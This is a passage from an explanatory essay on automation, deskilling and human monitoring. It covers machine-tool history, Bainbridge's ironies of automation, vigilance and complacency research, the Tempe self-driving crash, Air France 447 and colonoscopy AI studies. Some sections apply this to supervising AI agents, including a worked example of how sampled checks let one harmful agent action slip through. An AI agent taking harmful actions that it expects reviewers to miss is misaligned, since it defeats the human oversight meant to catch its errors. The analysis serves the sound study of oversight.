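The two plants differed in other ways. Kongsberg had a powerful union, which had hired its own computer researchers, and Norwegian law gave unions a right to information. So the comparison can't show that open controls made the factory more productive. But it does show that operators could edit programs on this kind of machine, and that the employer at Lynn made the rule against it.

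When Noble asked managers in a Connecticut plant why operators couldn't write their own programs, they said operators wouldn't know how to set feeds and speeds. He pointed out that the same operators probably did this on conventional machines. The managers then said that operators couldn't understand the programming language, but he had seen operators reading the punched tape to catch errors in advance. Finally, one manager conceded that they didn't want operators to write the programs.

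Large aircraft plants weren't typical, though. Kuttner and Fallows exchanged letters about this in the New York Review of Books after Fallows reviewed *Forces of Production*. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, said that aerospace accounted for less than 10 percent of installed numerical control. Most of it was in job shops, which make small orders for many customers. There Kuttner saw the opposite of deskilling (redesigning a job so that it needs less skill). Fallows admired the history in the book but was unconvinced that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

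Noble's own evidence partly supports them. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the new machines but soon changed their minds, because a program error could ruin the part or wreck an expensive machine. Some firms gave the job to their most skilled machinists and paid them a premium, while officially keeping the job in a low grade. So managers could forbid operators to change the program, but they often still needed someone who knew when it was wrong.

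### Bright's seventeen levels

Machine tools are only one industry. James Bright of Harvard Business School looked at a wider range in *Automation and Management* (1958), a study of thirteen advanced production systems, among them engine plants, a bakery, an oil refinery and a coal mine. He ranked machinery on seventeen levels according to how far it replaced a person's muscles, mental processes, judgment and control. Braverman reproduces the scheme and reports what Bright concluded about skill:

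| Levels | Who or what controls the work | What happens to the skill required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The worker, using bare hands, then hand tools, then powered tools | Rises |
| 5 to 8 | A mechanism, but one that still depends on the worker | Some skills rise, but the total falls |
| 9 to 11 | The machine, at least to the extent of signalling what it needs | Most skills fall |
| 12 to 17 | The machine, which adjusts its own action | Nearly everything falls steeply, often to nothing |

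Bright counted knowledge, experience, dexterity, attention, decision-making, education and responsibility among the worker's contributions. In his example, a metalworker needs dexterity to use a file. Guiding a powered tool takes more dexterity, along with the knowledge to set the tool up, so the worker has to become a machinist. Once the machine has an automatic cycle, an operator with less training is often enough. When the machine measures and corrects its own work, the operator mostly patrols. On a graph, skill rises to level 4 and then declines, a shape Bright called a hump.

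Bright also doubted the common view that automation would make up for this with many skilled maintenance jobs. One plant he studied had 700 maintenance workers, including 80 electricians, but needed only three or four competent electronic repairmen on each shift. Many electricians in these plants needed more training, but the tinsmiths, pipefitters, welders and carpenters apparently didn't.

The hump is only approximate. Bright presented it as a "suggested average experience", and other researchers have questioned whether the separate ratings can be added up. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, point out that studies of this type divided work into separate skills with no way to weigh one against another. A job that needs less dexterity but carries more responsibility could be counted as either a loss or a gain.

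Employers had the same problem when they set wages. In *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, a 1963 paper for labour arbitrators, Unterberger quotes Bright on an electrical firm that gave skill three points of weight, and one point each to responsibility, working conditions and the demands on the worker. Half the weight therefore went to skill, which an automated job might hardly use.

Unterberger had arbitrated a dispute about such a job in a pulp mill. Before automation, the operator worked beside two bleaching machines, testing the pulp, adjusting the flow and temperature of the water, and adding chemicals. The fumes sometimes forced him into another room. After automation, he sat in an air-conditioned control room with dials for all six of the mill's machines. He could slow or stop the process from there, and he had to report faults, but the company didn't let him go out and correct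 them by hand, even when he knew from experience what to do.

The company then argued that, strictly speaking, the job deserved a lower rating for responsibility because the operator could not prevent damage or waste. The union wanted a higher rating because he now looked after three times as many machines. Both had a point, since the operator was responsible for more equipment and could still stop it, but had lost most of his power to fix problems.

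Unterberger describes a consensus among researchers that operators need more skill while engineers are still getting the faults out of new equipment, and less once it runs smoothly. After that, the skill they need depends largely on what they are expected to do when something goes wrong. Operators who have to take control seem to need more skill than before, while those who only notify somebody seem to need less. Management therefore partly determines how much skill operators need when it writes their job description.

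### Is there a general law of deskilling?

Braverman used Bright's findings to support a much broader argument, that employers under capitalism use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution, giving the planning to a small group under management's control and the execution to lower-paid workers. His main example is numerical control, which divided the machinist's job between a programmer, a clerk who punched the tape and a machine operator.

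Braverman didn't think the technology required employers to split up the machinist's job. Machinists already knew the metal-cutting practice that programming called for, so they could have kept all of it. In his view, employers split the job because they preferred three cheaper workers. Braverman and Noble agree that employers had a choice, but disagree about how completely the split worked.

Noble criticises Braverman for treating what managers intended as if it were what happened on the shop floor, and the evidence on this point favours Noble. Braverman relies on a survey response from industry that put the cost of training an operator to make identical parts at about twelve times as much with conventional methods as with numerical control. He takes this to mean that four years of training could shrink to four months. But the comparison concerns making parts when the program is right, and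 gives little evidence of what an operator needs to know when the program is wrong.

Another dispute is whether Marx, whom Braverman claimed to be following, expected skills to rise under capitalism. In *Capital*, Marx writes that modern industry makes it a matter of life and death to replace the worker who repeats one small operation with a "fully developed individual", able to do many kinds of work. Braverman took this to be possible only after capitalism. *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (Adler, 1990) argues that Marx may have expected skills to rise under capitalism too, because technology keeps changing and industry needs people who can adapt. Adler notes that Marx next discusses technical and vocational schools as a development already under way.

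On this reading, deskilling is local and temporary within a long-term rise in skill. Adler concedes that the other reading has some initial plausibility, since Marx also thought that employers often met the need for flexibility by dismissing workers and hiring others. The argument is useful mainly because it separates short-term losses from long-term trends, but Marx's expectations are poor evidence of what happened in factories a century later.

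Adler and Borys tested the relationship with data on 20.3 million employees in American manufacturing, mostly from the 1980 census. They measured mechanisation by the value of equipment per worker, along with the type of production process, and matched each occupation to government ratings of what the work involved. From these ratings they derived five dimensions, including the complexity of the work, motor skills and social skills.

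More mechanised industries scored higher on some dimensions and lower on others. To combine the results, Adler and Borys estimated how much each dimension added to wages, after allowing for other influences on pay. If mechanisation changes dimension $k$ by $b_k$, and the labour market values that dimension at $w_k$, the overall effect is

$$\text{net change} = \sum_k w_k b_k$$

The study found a slight upgrading. This is evidence against a general law of deskilling, at least within manufacturing in one year, but the study didn't measure the operator's control. If an employer locks the override dial and pays the machinist the same, the machinist loses control without any change in the wage data. The study also compared different industries at one time, so it couldn't show how a job changed when a new machine arrived.

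Following individual jobs has problems of its own. Adler and Borys discuss a 1969 survey of 2,662 American jobs, which found that skill and influence had increased where a machine changed. But that finding was based on only 228 people who had stayed in the same job for five years. If an employer is more likely to replace a worker when the new machine needs less skill, the survey would have missed many of the jobs that got worse.

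Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, reviewed the wider literature and found a similar split. Studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in skill in the preceding years, while case studies of particular sectors found sharper rises and falls. He recommended measuring complexity separately from autonomy and control, and separating changes in what jobs involve from changes in how many people do each one.

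### How a job can lose skill while the workforce gains it

These findings can be reconciled. *Job Skill Requirements* (Handel 2020) distinguishes the skills a job requires from the skills a worker has. Even if researchers measure only what jobs require, the average skill requirement depends on the mix of jobs.

Suppose an imaginary factory employs 50 machinists and 50 labourers, and skill is measured by years of training. The factory then introduces numerical control, halves the training needed to operate a machine, and replaces half the labourers with programmers and electronics technicians.

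| Job | Workers before | Training before | Workers after | Training after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the machine | 50 | 4 years | 50 | 2 years |
| Programmer or technician | 0 | – | 25 | 5 years |
| Labourer | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Whole factory | 100 | 2 years on average | 100 | 2.25 years on average |

The change in the machinist's job lowers the factory average by one year ($0.5 \times 2$), but the new jobs raise it by 1.25 years ($0.25 \times 5$), so the workforce becomes more skilled. If the factory had hired 20 programmers and technicians and kept 30 labourers, the average would have stayed at two years. A national survey would then show no net change, even though every job at the machine needed half as much training as before.

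Early forecasts for numerical control did include new jobs of this kind. In one report, the United Nations industrial development agency, UNIDO, listed programmers, systems analysts and electronic maintenance workers among them, and said that a programmer had to understand how cutting speed, tool life and vibration affect one another. But a programmer with this knowledge can't help with a bad cut when off duty, as the night shift at Lynn knew. Oversight depends less on the average skill of the workforce than on whether the person at the machine has enough skill and is allowed to use it.

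### Which losses were choices

The operator would have lost some control with either kind of machine tool. A machinist using record-playback would also have stood by while the machine made every part after the first, which he recorded. Some five-axis surfaces were too difficult for anyone to cut under hand control. The pulp-mill operator lost direct contact with the process when he was moved to a control room, but the move also got him away from the fumes.

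The clearest choices were about who could edit a program, whether the override dial was locked, and whether an operator could leave the control room to fix a fault. Employers could have changed these rules without replacing the machines, and Kongsberg shows that a different rule could work. It is less certain that industry could have kept record-playback for ordinary parts, because hardly anyone tried it in regular production. It might have served small shops well, or proved too slow or inflexible once programming became cheap.

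The loss of skill was only partly a choice. Automatic cycles reduced the dexterity and attention that routine cutting needed, but employers decided whether to train operators in programming and whether to keep training machinists at all. Noble notes that managers justified numerical control by pointing to a shortage of skilled machinists, and asks why apprenticeship programmes had been shortened or abolished. Even if a factory unlocks an override dial, which takes a minute, it may need years to train someone who knows where to set it.

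## Why do people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works?

A machinist who has an unlocked dial and knows where to set it can still miss the moment when a cut goes wrong, because it is hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works. Attention fades during a long watch. People also check less when checking rarely finds a problem, and someone who no longer does the work loses track of its current state. The mule minder largely avoided these problems because several threads broke every minute, so there was always something to look at.

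### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and it bases its argument on other people's studies.

Designers may think of the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as possible. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator is also left with every task the designer couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to training and procedures, arguing that they depend on the same human variability that engineers try to suppress.

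The operator of an automatic system usually has two jobs left: watching it, and taking over or calling somebody more experienced when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the plant by hand used to be. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The out-of-practice operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. And since a takeover usually means something has already gone wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

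Watching looks easier, but Bainbridge thought people couldn't do it for long. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller may also hide the early stages of a fault by compensating for it. (A thermostat does this when a window has been left open. The room stays warm, and the first sign of trouble may be the heating bill.)

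Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. The owner installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator therefore can't follow each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept. She concludes that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

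She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She presents this as evidence that skill matters to people, but running the process manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

The objection about checking applies to some machines more than others. Some answers, such as a completed sudoku or a program that comes with thorough tests, are much easier to check than to produce. Bainbridge was also thinking of processes that keep moving while the operator decides. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a two-part essay that applies her paper to AI agents, Friedrichsen accepts that office work rarely has to be corrected within seconds. But he points out that an employer who expects work at the agent's speed puts the reviewer back under time pressure.

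### The fatigue of watching

The evidence that attention fades goes back to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed faint signals. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to press a key. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

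This decline in how often a watcher notices rare signals is called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, writes that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This slightly overstates Mackworth's result, since his watchers still caught over 70% of the signals in the second hour. But they knew that signals were coming, at a rate of 24 an hour, so a supervisor whose machine fails once a month has a much harder task.

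Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. This is plausible, but how far and how soon attention falls matters more to a designer.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. One explanation is that watching takes continuous effort, which uses up a limited supply of attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, leaving less for a sudden emergency. If they are right, giving the operator less work could make lapses in attention more likely.

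Both explanations may be right in different conditions. Bainbridge describes research in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. So reducing the workload probably helps an overloaded operator but may harm one who already has too little to do.

This pattern can also apply to AI agents, even though they produce a great deal of text and the screen is rarely still. Mackworth's pointer moved every second, so his watchers also had plenty to look at, but almost none of it required a response. Friedrichsen describes something similar in agents' plans, which often run to 50 or 100 lines, all in the same confident tone. Most plans are fine, and the occasional serious mistake may sit in the middle of a long one. Friedrichsen expects the problem to get worse as agents improve, because the reviewer will find fewer errors. This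 argument is based on experience, not on measured detection rates for people supervising agents.

### The economy of checking

A person may also check less because checking doesn't seem worth the time. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, exactly one of which is harmful, and a supervisor needs one minute to check each action. If the supervisor checks a randomly chosen share $f$ of them, and a check recognises the harmful action with probability $d$, then

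$$P(\text{catch}) = f \times d$$

| Actions checked | Time needed | Chance of a catch if checks are perfect | Chance if a check recognises the harmful action 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100% | 80% |
| 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 2% | 1.6% |

Checking only 100 actions saves 15 hours, but even with perfect checks, the harmful action then gets through nine times out of ten.

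Skipping checks can look sensible to a supervisor. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and a harmful action would take the company 5,000 minutes to repair, including 200 minutes of the supervisor's time. If a perfect check takes the supervisor one minute, it saves the company five minutes on average, so the company would want every action checked. But it saves the supervisor an average of only 12 seconds, a net loss of 48 seconds per check, so a supervisor who counted only their own time wouldn't check any.

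Experience will also tend to confirm the supervisor's decision. Someone who checks 100 actions in each of five such batches has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of missing all five harmful ones. If those errors are silent defects, the agent's record will then look perfect.

Random checking is a pessimistic assumption, because a supervisor can look at the commands that delete files and skip the ones that only read them. If the 100 riskiest-looking actions include the harmful one 70% of the time, checking them perfectly will catch it 70% of the time and take the same hour and 40 minutes. This still doesn't help the supervisor catch a harmful action that looks routine.

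The example also treats $d$ as fixed. In practice, someone who tried to check all 1,000 actions would get tired and recognise fewer errors. Because of this vigilance decrement, checking would become less useful as the time spent on it grew.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. The best-known experiment on it first appeared in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

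Each operator worked through 12 ten-minute blocks, spread over four sessions. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each block, and the operator had to catch any malfunctions that the automatic system missed. For some operators, the system caught the same number in every block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two rates from one block to the next. In the last two blocks, the system stopped working completely.

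The groups performed similarly in the first block, but people with the varying system did better in every later block. After the fourth block, they caught over 80% of the failures, while people with the constant system still caught few. When the system stopped working, the constant-system group improved but never caught up.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the work in full in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people over two experiments. The difference between constant and varying reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people had no other task, the difference disappeared and they detected failures very efficiently. This suggests that people with three tasks were giving less attention to the one that seemed not to need it, and that fatigue wasn't the main problem.

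Among people whose system had a constant error rate, it made no significant difference whether the system missed two malfunctions in ten minutes or seven. If they had been carefully weighing the time spent checking against the risk of an error, they should have watched the worse system more closely. The 1992 report suggests that people form an early impression of an unchanging machine and then stop revising it. Saving time may therefore explain why people checked less, but it doesn't predict well how much less. The experiment also used systems much less reliable than most real ones, so it doesn't show what happens when a machine fails once in a thousand times.

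Complacency differs from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight when making a decision. A driver shows automation bias by following the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or by missing an obvious turning because the satnav didn't announce it. A complacent supervisor doesn't look at the agent's plan, while a biased one may read all of it and still accept a doubtful step because the agent proposed it.

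### Losing the picture

Even someone who watches a machine carefully may take over slowly or badly, because they haven't been doing the work themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Similarly, a passenger can watch the road for a whole journey and still be unable to find the way home, because the driver made all the decisions.

Bainbridge's explanation is that operators remember what they have predicted and decided, such as which tank will need attention next, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in quickly when an automatic plant goes wrong doesn't have that time, and must act on very little information.

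Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which people worked with a computer adviser. The level of automation ranged from none to full, where the system made the decisions itself. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide what to do. Under full automation, they had taken in the basic facts about as well as people working by hand, but understood less of what those facts meant. Intermediate levels, which kept the person involved in the decision, did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out a decision to receiving one.

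This loss doesn't always happen. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people handed over one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes and then took it back, four times. They did no worse afterwards. This is weak evidence about someone who has been watching for months, because each group had only six people and each handover lasted only ten minutes.

Bainbridge also mentions a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less when the difficulty came from conditions outside the aircraft, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. In an emergency, the autopilot probably gave them time to think. Automation may therefore help operators understand a situation, if they use the spare time to do so.

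### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains an unusually detailed record of a supervisor at work, because a camera in the car filmed her.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental system that Uber had fitted to a Volvo was driving the car on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route in Tempe, Arizona. The operator's job was to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

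| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend, about 243 feet away; the system predicts that the object will stay in the next lane | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | The system reclassifies the pedestrian as a bicycle | Is looking down |
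| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Is looking down |
| About 1 | Is still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed not to brake hard to reduce the impact. In both situations, Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

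The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The street lighting was good enough to see her, and nothing blocked the view. But the operator looked up only about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

Her phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16, before the car left for the public road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down on the same stretch of road for 26.5 seconds without a break.

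The NTSB calls this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The show was already playing when the trip began, so her attention can't simply have faded along the way. A better explanation is that checking seemed to bring little benefit. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and may have come to expect that nothing would go wrong if she looked away. But this is an inference about her state of mind, and people also watch television at work because they are bored.

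She could respond quickly to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, one sounded because the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert for the crash itself sounded a fifth of a second before impact, so it would have been almost useless even to someone watching the road.

Uber had also weakened its checks. Test cars had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when the company gave both jobs to one operator to run more cars. Supervisors could watch recordings from the inward-facing cameras but rarely did. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, which suggests the problem went beyond one person. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while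 impaired by drugs.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Some safety researchers prefer not to use the word "complacency". An article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, *Complacency*, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor design. The article also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to ask instead whether people recognised a risk and, if so, why they accepted it.

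A British rail investigation shows why her questions are more useful. It classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers it examined, a category so broad that it gives an employer little idea of what to change. In one of the near misses, at Bessacarr in 2015, the team had already walked back along the line once while trains were running, without trouble, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. They all agreed that they had been complacent, but it is more useful to know that the earlier success had changed how they judged the risk.

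Complacency is also hard to measure, because nobody can say that a person checked too little without first saying how much checking was warranted. In the example of the 1,000 actions, if the harmful one would waste only 200 minutes of everyone's time in total, it makes sense to check nothing, and a supervisor who misses it hasn't been complacent. A definition of complacency used to classify American aviation incidents refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", but after an accident, almost any assumption that the system was working will look unjustified.

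The 1992 experiment is open to this objection as well. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch whatever the automatic system missed. People who neglected the gauges were following the first instruction but not the second. Parasuraman and colleagues showed convincingly that people missed more failures when the system's reliability was constant, but it is less clear that these people were doing anything wrong.

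If Bainbridge is right that some monitoring jobs are impossible, then it is a mistake to call the watcher complacent, because nobody could have done better for long. The Tempe operator's case is less clear. She could have put the phone away, and an operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to brake. But Uber needed somebody to watch constantly, on every lap, for months, and according to the NTSB's summary of the research, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

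The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which didn't depend on anyone's attention. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. With the factory braking on and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

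## What happens to a person's skill when a machine does the work?

An operator who looks up in time still has to know what to do, and that knowledge may suffer when a machine has been doing the work for months or years. A person who learned the job by hand can get rusty, while a person who has only ever worked with the machine may never learn the job at all. Someone who has driven with a satnav for ten years may forget back roads they once knew. Someone who learned to drive with one may never have known them. (In this section, "deskilling" means only the loss of a skill through disuse.)

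To show that a skill has faded, researchers have to know how good the person used to be, while showing that a skill never formed requires comparing similar beginners who learned with and without the machine. People may also score poorly without the machine simply because they are used to help and don't try as hard when it is missing.

### Which flying skills fade

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. Airline pilots are in a similar position with hand-flying, and the research on them shows most clearly which skills fade first.

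*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a classic experiment published in 1971 by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

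Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. To see how this affects them, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working pilots, with nearly 18,000 hours of experience on average, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but kept on the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two sometimes turned both off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

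The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time on autopilot, 23% of the time by hand with the flight director, and 15% of the time by hand without it. These differences weren't statistically significant. The clearest problem came after an abandoned landing, when pilots missed 38% of assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 6% with both off. A decline in hand-flying skill doesn't easily explain this, since the pilots did better with less automation.

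Navigation without the flight computer went worse:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Almost all of them could still work the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally handles.

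The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed system, 15 pilots slowed enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots triggered it at least four times.

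This is good evidence that the pilots were worse at the thinking tasks than at handling the aircraft, but weaker evidence that automation was the cause. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by hand. Diagnosing a strange instrument reading may always have been hard. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, and lost the skill that way. This is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and those who found the task difficult may have been the ones whose minds wandered.

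Hand control does fade somewhat. In a 2010 study that Casner and colleagues cite, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues measured how accurately airline pilots held their flight path and how they moved the controls, and found that very recent flying experience was related to control technique. *Flying the Needles*, a study of approaches to landing, similarly found that recent practice predicted fine control much better than total experience or the time since flight school, and that long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings per hour in the air, so a captain with very many hours may have had little recent practice at landing, which needs the most precise handling.

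But both studies compare different pilots with one another. A pilot who enjoys hand-flying may do more of it and also be better at it, which would exaggerate the effect of practice.

### Air France 447

The airspeed fault in the simulator resembles the one that began the best-known accident in this area, the crash of an Air France Airbus A330 into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board were killed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

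Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes outside the aircraft that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on his rest break. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the copilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

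The BEA found that neither copilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. People often cite the crash as a case of pilots who had forgotten how to fly, but these two had probably never learned the skills for this particular task. The crew also failed to recognise the stall, which is a problem of diagnosis more than of handling.

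The aircraft's warnings and displays made the stall harder to diagnose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds but stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, the right response, the warning started again. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared, and at times displayed commands to pull up. No instrument showed the crew the angle at which the air was meeting the wings, which would have revealed the stall directly.

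The BEA also described the effect of surprise and the breakdown of teamwork between the two copilots. Other crews had lost airspeed readings to ice before, and Air France had only just begun to replace the probes. Better hand-flying in the first minute might have saved the aircraft, but so might better probes or a warning that kept sounding. The accident is therefore poor evidence of how much skill pilots lose through automation.

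### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most widely discussed evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

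*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

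The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5. Another way to express the change is as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding an adenoma after and before:

$$\frac{0.224/0.776}{0.284/0.716} \approx 0.73$$

After adjusting for factors including patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 for detecting at least one adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI after doctors had begun using it, compared with before. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the adenomas that doctors missed were probably mostly less serious.

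The main weakness is that the centres' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this workload could have left doctors more tired or with less time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that there was no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, so it isn't possible to check whether they were rushing.

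The examinations with AI also suggest that something besides the software changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 186 of those 734 patients (25.3%). Across all 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, the rate was 24.0%, well below the original 28.4%. AI raises the detection rate in most randomised trials, so if nothing else had changed, the examinations that used it would probably have had a higher rate than the earlier ones. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

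Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had come to depend on it and did worse without it. Their data can't show whether this is true. They also note that the fall was larger at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. This could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to precede a more ordinary three months even when nothing else changes.

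Two later studies found no such decline. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI held steady, and doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them. The study was observational, but three years should be long enough for any large effect to show.

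In the other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
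| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
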